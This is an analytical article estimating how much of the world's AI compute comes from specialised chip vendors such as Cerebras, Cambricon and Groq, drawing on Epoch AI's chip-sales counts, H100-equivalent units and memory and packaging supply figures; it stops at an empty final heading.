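# The share of AI compute supplied by specialised chip vendors outside the largest cloud providers

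## Which vendors and which measures of compute are meant

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models. A few large companies design most of the world's supply. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, followed by Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres. Much smaller companies also design AI accelerators as their main business, including Cerebras in California, Cambricon in Beijing and, until December 2025, Groq.

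These specialised vendors supply a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, probably a few per cent at most. The main public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips the large designers sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the combined share of the designers it doesn't count at probably less than 10% of the world's stock of AI compute, and that share includes Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Cambricon, the only specialised vendor it counts, contributed less than half a per cent of the compute that the counted designers sold in 2025. Any more exact figure depends on which companies one includes and which unit one uses to measure the share.

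### Who counts as a specialised vendor

Most AI chip companies design their chips and leave the manufacturing to others. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Counting chips by manufacturer would therefore show little about competition, so counting them by designer is more useful.

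Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators to all kinds of outside customers, and Intel has tried to do the same with its Gaudi chips. Google (with its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU), Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia), Microsoft (Maia) and Meta (MTIA) design in-house cloud chips mainly for their own data centres, although Google has decided to sell some TPUs directly to buyers such as the AI company Anthropic. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, belongs in a separate category. US export controls restricted its access to the chipmaker TSMC, so its Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.

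A specialised vendor is a company whose main business is designing AI accelerators, excluding the large cloud providers and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei. The definition has to exclude Nvidia by name because AI accelerators are now its main business too. Cerebras, SambaNova, Cambricon and the smaller Chinese firms MetaX and Iluvatar clearly fit the definition.

Broadcom is the largest of the companies that are harder to classify. Google sets the high-level architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, so Google in effect buys its own chips from Broadcom. Broadcom looks like a giant AI chip vendor by revenue, but if chips are credited to the company whose design they are, it is a design partner, which turns a customer's design into a product and manages its supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset on chip components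 takes the second approach, crediting TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, and nothing to Broadcom or to Amazon's partners Marvell and Alchip. This approach is harder to apply when the customer is an AI laboratory. OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom and plans to install it in its own data centres, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports. OpenAI is neither a chip company nor a large cloud provider, but its arrangement with Broadcom resembles Google's, so Jalapeño fits most naturally with the in-house chips.

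In China, ownership makes some vendors hard to classify. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, one of the country's largest cloud providers, so its chips seem to fall in the same category as TPUs. Yet Levi Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, names T-Head alongside Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon as a supplier with a growing role in the Chinese market. Kunlunxin is similarly ambiguous because its parent, Baidu, runs a cloud business as well as a search engine. etn.se's *Kineserna som äter Nvidias lunch*, a Swedish trade article that draws on Reuters, ranks both Alibaba and Baidu ahead of Cambricon among sellers of AI chips in China in 2025, so including or excluding them changes the Chinese figure considerably. Hygon has no cloud parent, but it is borderline because it also sells general-purpose server processors, which makes it doubtful that accelerators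 are its main business. A strict count omits T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon.

Chips that Groq supplied before its deal with Nvidia count towards the specialised share, and later ones count towards Nvidia's. *The Inference Stack* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought Groq's intellectual property and took on its senior engineers for $20 billion on 24 December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Groq's former chief architect presenting the next Groq chip as an Nvidia product by August 2026.

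Compute is counted by the vendor that supplied the chip, regardless of who operates it. A Cerebras system in one of Oracle's data centres still counts as Cerebras supply. A small cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips adds nothing to the specialised share, even if it is independent of Google and Amazon. Data on ownership can be mistaken for data on supply. Epoch AI also tallies who owns AI compute, and finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own the most. The tally leaves out chips that Microsoft and Meta designed themselves, so their totals consist entirely of chips designed by other companies.

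### Four units for one share

The simplest measure is the number of chips, but it gives a modest inference card (used to run a trained model to produce answers) the same weight as a flagship processor. Companies also disagree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced six million Blackwell processors through October 2025; Epoch AI reads this as three million, because each Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon and Huang counted both. Cerebras, by contrast, builds a single processor about the size of a whole silicon wafer.

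Revenue is often the only figure that a company has to publish. Analysts estimate the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by an average selling price. Revenue is a biased measure of compute because some designers sell chips at a large profit and others supply themselves. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while an Nvidia H100 sells for more than $20,000. The Trainium2 is specified to perform about two-thirds as many operations per second as the H100. A dollar spent on Trainium2 therefore represents several times as much computing capacity as a dollar of H100 sales, so a ranking by revenue overstates the compute supplied by the vendor with the higher margin.

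Large supply contracts are often stated in megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the public database behind its count, calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. The data centre typically needs about twice that total because it also has to power servers, networking and cooling. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's 700-watt Jalapeño takes 1.18 kilowatts of utility power including the equipment around it, and Nvidia's 1,400-watt GB300 takes 2.55 kilowatts. Comparing one vendor's contract, stated in facility power, with another vendor's chip power overstates the first vendor's share by nearly a factor of two.

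The fourth unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses every chip as a multiple of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines it this way:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation, a precision AI developers now use widely for both training and inference. "Dense" means the figure excludes the extra speed some makers advertise for calculations with many zeros. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPU v7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e.

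An invented market with two vendors shows how much a vendor's share can vary with the unit used to measure it. The large vendor sells 900,000 chips at $30,000 each, and each chip draws 1,200 watts and provides 2.5 H100e of compute. The small vendor sells 100,000 chips at $10,000 each, and each chip draws 600 watts and provides 0.5 H100e.

| Unit | Large vendor | Small vendor | Small vendor's share |
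|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| Chip power | 1,080 MW | 60 MW | 5.3% |
| Revenue | $27 billion | $1 billion | 3.6% |
| H100e | 2,250,000 | 50,000 | 2.2% |

The small vendor has about a tenth of this market when measured in chips, but only about a fiftieth when measured in compute. If it instead reached the same 50,000 H100e with 1,000 very large processors of 50 H100e each, its share of compute would stay at 2.2%, but its share of chips would drop to about 0.1%. In the real market, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity, by Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. Growth rates also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 when counted in chips, but doubled when counted in compute, because Google moved to a more powerful model.

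H100e is the best of the four measures for a question about compute, and the shares that follow are in H100e unless another unit is named. But it is calculated from chips' specification sheets, and two chips with the same peak rate can differ in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit for an independent estimate of China's supply, with the same reservations, because there is no better alternative.

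A vendor's share of inference capacity can depend heavily on the measure used. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index rates a chip by how many requests it could serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about 73% of the world's capacity on this measure and 50% of the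 world's peak compute. The index is also only a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

This uncertainty affects the specialised vendors more than it affects Nvidia. Groq and Cerebras built their businesses on low latency, meaning a short wait for each answer, which H100e does not measure.

### New capacity and installed stock

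A share can refer to new capacity (the compute delivered in a given period) or to installed stock (all the compute delivered so far). Epoch AI counts a chip when its buyer receives it, which may be some time before the chip runs in a data centre. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent deliveries are much larger than old ones. It estimates that roughly half of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year.

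A vendor's share of the stock is the average of its shares of new capacity in every year so far, weighted by how much compute the whole market added each year. If the vendor grows faster than the market, its share of the stock is lower than its share of the latest year's new capacity. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the market might add 16, 40 and 100 units of compute in three successive years. If a small vendor multiplies its output by five each year and adds 0.12, 0.6 and 3 units, it supplies 3% of new capacity in the third year but only 2.4% of the stock (3.72 of 156 units).

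The gap is modest in this example because the third year alone makes up nearly two-thirds of the stock. It is wider for a vendor that grows from almost nothing within a few quarters, as a start-up with one very large contract can. New capacity shows more clearly where supply is heading, but the stock is a better measure of what AI developers can use today.

### Memory and packaging

Most leading accelerators need three scarce inputs, which Epoch AI lists as logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the logic die, so that data travels only a short distance. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. TSMC then joins the dies and memory stacks into one accelerator through a packaging process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

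Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for 63% of spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips at the end of 2025. Packaging accounted for 15% and logic dies for about 13 to 14%.

Some specialised vendors avoid HBM and use SRAM, a much faster memory on the logic die itself. The extra speed helps when a language model generates text, because the processor must read the model's active parameters, the numbers set in training, for every token. *The Inference Stack* compares the Groq 3 chip, whose SRAM delivers 150 terabytes per second, with Nvidia's Rubin processor, whose HBM delivers 22. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up 31 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. Ignoring other delays, reading it once takes about 1.4 milliseconds at Rubin's rate and 0.2 milliseconds at Groq's.

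SRAM is fast, but chips that rely on it hold much less data. A Groq 3 chip holds about 500 megabytes, while a Rubin processor holds 288 gigabytes, about 576 times as much. Tom's Hardware calculates that a 31-billion-parameter model that fits easily into one Rubin needs about 62 Groq chips just to store it, and that a very large model needs more than a thousand. Counting chips can therefore greatly overstate an SRAM vendor's share of the computing work.

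The type of memory a vendor uses also determines which methods can detect it. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that statistics on HBM carry almost no information about designs like those of Groq and Cerebras, which do not depend on it. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, so its production draws on the world's HBM supply.

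## Epoch AI's count of chips sold, and what it leaves out

Calculating a vendor's share of AI compute requires an estimate of the total sold by all vendors. Epoch AI has published one in its database of chip sales since January 2026. The first version covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and totalled more than 15 million H100e (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). That version's figures for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025. Epoch AI has since revised several estimates and added Cambricon, and it now puts the total at about 20 million H100e.

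Most chip designers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers. For Nvidia, AMD, Google and Cambricon, it starts from revenue. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a figure the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' estimates.

### From revenue to compute

The revenue method divides each chip's revenue by its average selling price to get the number sold, then converts that number into H100e. Nvidia is the best-documented case. It reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI uses the Compute figure, which was $111.0 billion for the nine months from February to October 2025. A little of that comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts between 95% and 99% of it as hardware sales.

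Epoch AI then divides the revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, but its executives give clues when they present results. For example, they said that the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in one quarter of 2025.

Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200), or $25,000 each. Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72, with networking and other equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of GB200 chips costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Some of the rack price counts as Networking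 revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300, which has more memory.

The table below applies the method to Nvidia's sales from July to September 2025, using the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data. The revenue column is a reconstruction based on multiplying the estimated number of chips by the average price. "B200" and "B300" include chips sold in GB200 and GB300 systems.

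| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 (for China) | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

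How Epoch AI divides revenue among chip models matters almost as much as the prices. A billion dollars of H100 sales represents 40,000 H100e, but a billion dollars of B200 sales represents about 68,000. If Epoch AI assigns too much revenue to the older chip, it underestimates the compute that Nvidia sold.

Timing adds a smaller error. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts between them by assuming that sales are constant within each period, although they usually rise.

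Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to express the uncertainty in its estimates. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as a chip's price or its share of revenue, from a range that the researchers consider plausible. It then calculates the number of chips sold, and repeats the process many times. Epoch AI publishes the median and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the B300 in this quarter, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Most intervals in the database are wider, with the top about twice the bottom. The intervals reflect only the ranges that the researchers chose, so a wrong assumption can put the true number outside them.

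### Checking the Nvidia estimate

Huang's disclosures allow a partial check of Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips and, if each package counts as one chip, three million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The two totals differ by only about 2%, but the model has 460,000 fewer Blackwells and 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang reported. The gap is larger in compute because one Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e. If Huang's figures are exact, the model understates Nvidia's compute by almost 0.9 million H100e. The true gap could be smaller, since some of the missing chips may be B100s, a less powerful Blackwell chip. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell prices slightly too high, but it has not resolved the difference.

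The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's disclosed number. They then raised their price assumptions, and the estimate of total Hopper sales ended up almost unchanged. Because they used Huang's figure to set the prices, it is not an independent test of the model. The Blackwell comparison is the better test, and there the model's estimate is about 15% too low.

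### The other designers

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI cannot count them by dividing chip revenue by price. It instead estimates how much Google pays its design partner, Broadcom. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. About $13 billion of that (65%) came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google.

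The price per chip comes from an estimate of production cost. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, which it puts at 50% to 65%:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. At a margin of 57.5%, the middle of the range, its price is about $4,100. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Google received 729,000 of these chips and 51,000 of the newer TPU v7, which together provided 796,000 H100e.

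The v7's price is less certain. Epoch AI's median is $12,000, close to the figure reported by The Information, a technology news site, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips. This uncertainty matters more for 2026 than for 2025, because large-scale production of the v7 began only after the period covered by the 2025 estimates.

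AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre division, which sells both AI accelerators and ordinary server processors. The company said its accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI has to estimate the accelerators' share of the division's revenue, and its estimate for the second quarter ranges from 25% to 40%.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead compares outside estimates, which disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail than the others. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

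### World totals

For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's database gives the following estimates.

| Designer | H100e sold, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | Reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Estimated share of divisional revenue |
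| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | Disclosed total, spread over time |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Analysts' estimates for the year |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | |

Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 relatively weak chips in all of 2025, would add roughly 0.2%. The Huawei figure is a quarter of the annual estimate, and the Amazon figure comes from spreading a cumulative total over two years, so neither can show whether the company's sales rose or fell during the quarter.

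Epoch AI states that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025. This is the natural total against which to measure a specialised vendor's output that year, but it is a rounded minimum. Adding the fourth-quarter table to the three earlier quarters, with the later, lower estimate of Amazon's sales, gives about 13.7 million. On that sum, 2025 accounts for about two-thirds of all the compute sold so far, compared with half if the rounded totals are used. Dividing by 10 million therefore overstates a small vendor's share. A vendor that supplied 50,000 H100e during the year would have 0.5% of 10 million but less than 0.4% of 13.7 million.

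The cumulative total of 20 million is consistent with Epoch AI's other published figures, though they probably share the same sales model. *Is a compute crunch coming* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025 and puts them at roughly 40% of the world's supply. At about 2.5 H100e each, these chips provide 8.6 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 21 million.

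A more recent estimate from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. That is close to the 781,000 chips estimated for the third quarter of 2025, but about 2.5 times as much compute. A small vendor whose output stayed level over that year would have kept pace with Google in chips but fallen far behind in compute.

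### The designers outside the count

Epoch AI judges that all the chip designers it does not track probably supplied less than 10% of the world's stock between them. Published estimates of the specialised vendors' combined share have little other basis.

Epoch AI gives three grounds for it. The first is research on individual companies, which it describes as "relatively limited and shallow in most cases". The second is supply-chain analysis, using industry estimates of how much high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging each designer buys. The third is what Epoch AI calls tacit knowledge: if another company had reached the scale of AMD or of Amazon's Trainium, people who follow the industry would be hearing more about it.

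The company research covers six companies. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most of these are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If Meta had 500,000 chips at a fifth of an H100 each, they would add the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or half a per cent of the world's stock. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chips. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks that Meta and Microsoft each produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Intel, the third large company of the six, missed its sales target in 2024.

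The other three are specialised vendors, and there is little evidence about them. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the counted chips were worth. Epoch AI found limited information on Cerebras's revenue or shipments. It knew of no concrete public figures for SambaNova's sales, but says it had not looked hard.

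Epoch AI adds that any company missing from this list is likely to be less established and may not have sold any chips. That is wrong for China. The overview names no Chinese company, but Alibaba and Baidu each sold more AI chips in China in 2025 than Cambricon did, according to etn.se's ranking. The mistake probably has little effect on the total. Cambricon sold less than 30,000 H100e in 2025, so even a few companies several times its size would add only one or two per cent to a stock of 20 million. But it shows that little research lies behind the claim about smaller companies.

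Epoch AI has added only one chip designer, Cambricon, since the database opened. Cambricon was unusually easy to include because its annual report gives the number of chips it made and sold. The count still leaves out Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova.

The database also leaves out some chips from the designers it does cover. When Epoch AI last described its Amazon estimates, in February 2026, it omitted Amazon's Trainium3 because it had too little information about the chip. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025. The count also excludes gaming graphics cards, although some researchers use them for small AI projects.

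### How much weight the 10% can bear

If 20 million H100e is at least 90% of the world's stock, the uncounted designers' chips total at most about 2.2 million H100e. AMD sold about 1.2 million H100e in 2024 and 2025 combined, so that limit would allow for an uncounted vendor considerably larger than AMD. The argument from tacit knowledge rules out such a vendor, which suggests that the uncounted share is well below 10%, unless there are many uncounted vendors of moderate size.

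The argument from tacit knowledge is weaker for a group of small companies. It is hard to imagine overlooking a company the size of AMD or Amazon, which each account for about 5% of the world's compute. Five companies with 1% each would be much easier to overlook, and together they would supply about as much as AMD. Supply-chain analysis can identify some of them, but memory figures don't include vendors such as Groq and Cerebras.

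Even a well-researched estimate can be far off. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and noted in its data that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

Epoch AI based its original figure on two large data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It used satellite images and company statements to estimate that the two sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Estimating a world total from this requires guessing what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at the two sites (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). Epoch AI later published a version of this calculation that gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90%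 interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The disclosed number is just above the bottom of that range.

The correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, at about 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e. That is about 25 times Cambricon's output in 2025, and about a third of the maximum that all the uncounted designers combined could have under the 10% ceiling. Amazon is also much easier to study than most start-ups, because its huge data centres are visible from space and several analysts follow its chips.

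An earlier revision had changed the total by about as much in the other direction. On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, after experts said that Google switches from one TPU model to the next faster than the researchers had assumed. This added about 0.8 million H100e, bringing the TPU total to about 3.1 million. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5% and their cost by less than 3%. Compute rose much more because the newer chips provide far more of it per dollar. A billion dollars buys about 73,000 H100e of the TPU v5e, but about 229,000 H100e of the v6e.

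The Trainium2 correction, the TPU revision and the unresolved gap in Nvidia's Blackwell sales each amount to between 0.7 million and 0.9 million H100e, or around 4% of the world's stock. The specialised vendors' combined output may well be smaller than any one of these amounts. That output therefore cannot be measured by subtracting the designers that Epoch AI counts from an estimate of the whole market, because errors in the large numbers would swamp the result.

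The same errors matter much less when the total is used only as a denominator. Suppose a vendor supplied 200,000 H100e out of a stock of 20 million, a share of 1%. If the true stock were 0.7 million smaller, the vendor's share would be 1.04%. So the count is good enough to turn a known output into a share, but the output itself has to come from evidence about the vendor.

### How shares change with the unit

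Epoch AI's data for Nvidia and Google show how the choice of unit affects actual shares. The figures below come from the January 2026 version of the data, and the last column gives Google's share of the two companies' combined total.

| Measure, third quarter of 2025 | Nvidia | Google | Google's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,032,000 | 781,000 | 43% |
| H100e | 2,373,000 | 796,000 | 25% |
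| Chip power | 1,270 MW | 326 MW | 20% |
| Spending | $39.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 8% |

Google looks nearly as large as Nvidia when measured by number of chips, but less than a tenth as large when measured by spending. This is largely because Google pays only Broadcom's profit margin rather than Nvidia's. Specialised vendors sell to outside customers, as Nvidia does, so comparing their revenue with Google's spending on TPUs would exaggerate how much compute they supply.

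On Li's Inference Performance Index, Blackwell's share of agentic inference capacity by mid-2026 was much larger than its share of peak compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes about 47% of the inference capacity to the B300 and GB300, 26% to the B200 and GB200, and 14% to Google's TPU v7. The remaining 13% came from all the other chips in the count, including the H100, older TPUs, Trainium and chips from AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

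Besides memory and the links between chips, the index reflects support for low-precision arithmetic, which favours the newest chips. The GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit compute of an H200, but its inference capacity on the index is eight times as high. This is also why agentic inference capacity grew much faster than peak compute in the year to mid-2026, even at the low end of its 90% interval (4.2 to 5.1 times). The jump from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large, and Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. Nvidia's next platform, the Vera Rubin VR200, improves on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

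A small vendor's share of agentic inference capacity can be lower than its share of peak compute. Chips other than Blackwell provide half of the world's peak compute but only 27% of its agentic inference capacity. If a vendor has 1% of peak compute and its chips perform like the average of that group, it has about 0.5% of inference capacity. This comparison suits vendors such as Cambricon, whose main chip uses high-bandwidth memory much as an older Nvidia chip does.

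To estimate world capacity, Epoch AI combines the index with its chip sales data, which include neither Groq nor Cerebras. The published shares therefore leave out the two best-known vendors that rely on SRAM. If Groq's chips were added, the index would probably rate them poorly. It is built around long requests, so their small memory would count heavily against them, and it gives no direct credit for the short waiting times that Groq's customers pay for.

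## Estimating the remainder from packaging and memory supply

Component supply puts another limit on how much compute the uncounted designers can have produced. If the largest designers used 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a year, everyone else had to build their HBM-based chips from the other 10%. Epoch AI has estimated these shares for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its estimates cover HBM, CoWoS packaging and advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which chipmakers cut processor dies. The calculation is a subtraction:

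remainder = world supply of a component − amount the four designers used

### World supply

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by manufacturing generation, so Epoch AI can estimate the number of logic wafers much as it estimates Nvidia's chips. It uses the 3 nm and 5 nm generations, which supply the dies for current accelerators. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity in these generations, so the world total is about 445,000. Adding the 5 nm wafers and the other three quarters gives about 3.8 million wafers for the year.

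TSMC assembles many packages on each CoWoS wafer before cutting them apart. It does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate it was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between those dates and adds up the monthly capacity, which gives about 640,000 wafers for 2025.

For HBM, Epoch AI works in dollars:

world HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's share of the market

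Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, so $2 billion of revenue and a 20% share would mean a $10 billion market. The revenue figures come mainly from SK Hynix and Micron, and the market shares from the research firm Counterpoint. Epoch AI checks the results against Micron's figures for the whole market, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. It considers its annual totals more reliable than its estimate for any single quarter.

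### What the four designers used

Epoch AI estimates demand by using its chip sales database to work out which parts the chips needed and when. It assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the CoWoS and HBM in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter.

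Unsold chips use up components too. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. In *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley report, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) estimate that one CoWoS wafer yields 27 H200s, so this stock took about 26,000 wafers, or 4% of the year's supply. If Epoch AI had counted only sales, those wafers would have been included in the remainder, as if other designers had used them.

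The formula for packaging is:

CoWoS wafers = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. Chan and colleagues put 14 B300s on a wafer, about half the number of H200s, because each B300 has two large dies and eight memory stacks. With an illustrative yield of 90%, Nvidia needed:

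541,000 ÷ (14 × 0.90) ≈ 43,000 wafers

About 29,000 of these count towards the second quarter and 14,000 towards the third. The total depends heavily on the yield. In a separate cost estimate for the similar B200, Epoch AI allows for yields between 65% and 95%, which would put the B300 total between 59,000 wafers at the lowest yield and 41,000 at the highest. Morgan Stanley's calculation has no yield term, so its figure of 14 may already exclude failed packages, in which case the total is about 39,000.

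HBM demand in dollars is likewise the number of chips times the memory per chip times the price per gigabyte, divided by the packaging yield. A B200 holds 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte, so its memory costs about $2,880. At a 90% packaging yield, that rises to about $3,200 per working chip because the memory in failed packages is lost.

### The shares in 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's results for the year. The CoWoS and logic totals are sums or back-calculations from its published figures.

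| Component | World supply, 2025 | Nvidia's share | Four designers' share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | 69% | 90% | $3.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 59% | 87% | 83,000 wafers |
| Logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 3.8 million wafers | 7% | 10% | 3.4 million wafers |

In an earlier version, Epoch AI estimated that the four designers used more than 90% of the supply of both HBM and CoWoS, and about 12% of logic wafers. Most of the difference from the current version comes from the supply figures. The current version counts each chip's components in the quarter when they went into it, and compares them with that quarter's supply. The earlier one compared the chips of 2025 with components from a window that began in 2024, when factories produced less, so its figure for CoWoS supply was only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Dividing the current estimate of CoWoS use,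 about 557,000 wafers, by the middle of that range gives 92%. For logic wafers, the earlier version also assumed a lag of 16 weeks. It assumed that half of unfinished chips had reached the packaging stage, while the current version assumes 70% for Nvidia.

Outside estimates mostly agree on the large designers. JP Morgan puts AMD at 52,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI puts it at 55,000. But small disagreements about large companies can change the remainder a lot. TrendForce, a research firm, estimates that the same four designers took 95% of HBM by value, which halves the remainder to 5%. Epoch AI itself finds about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated HBM use in 2025 exceeds its estimate of the entire supply.

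Errors in the chip sales database also affect the remainder. Epoch AI's count may be missing 460,000 Blackwell chips, which would have needed another 33,000 CoWoS wafers at 14 chips per wafer. Including them would shrink the CoWoS remainder from 13% to about 8%, before any offsetting cut to the estimate for older chips.

### What the remainder contains

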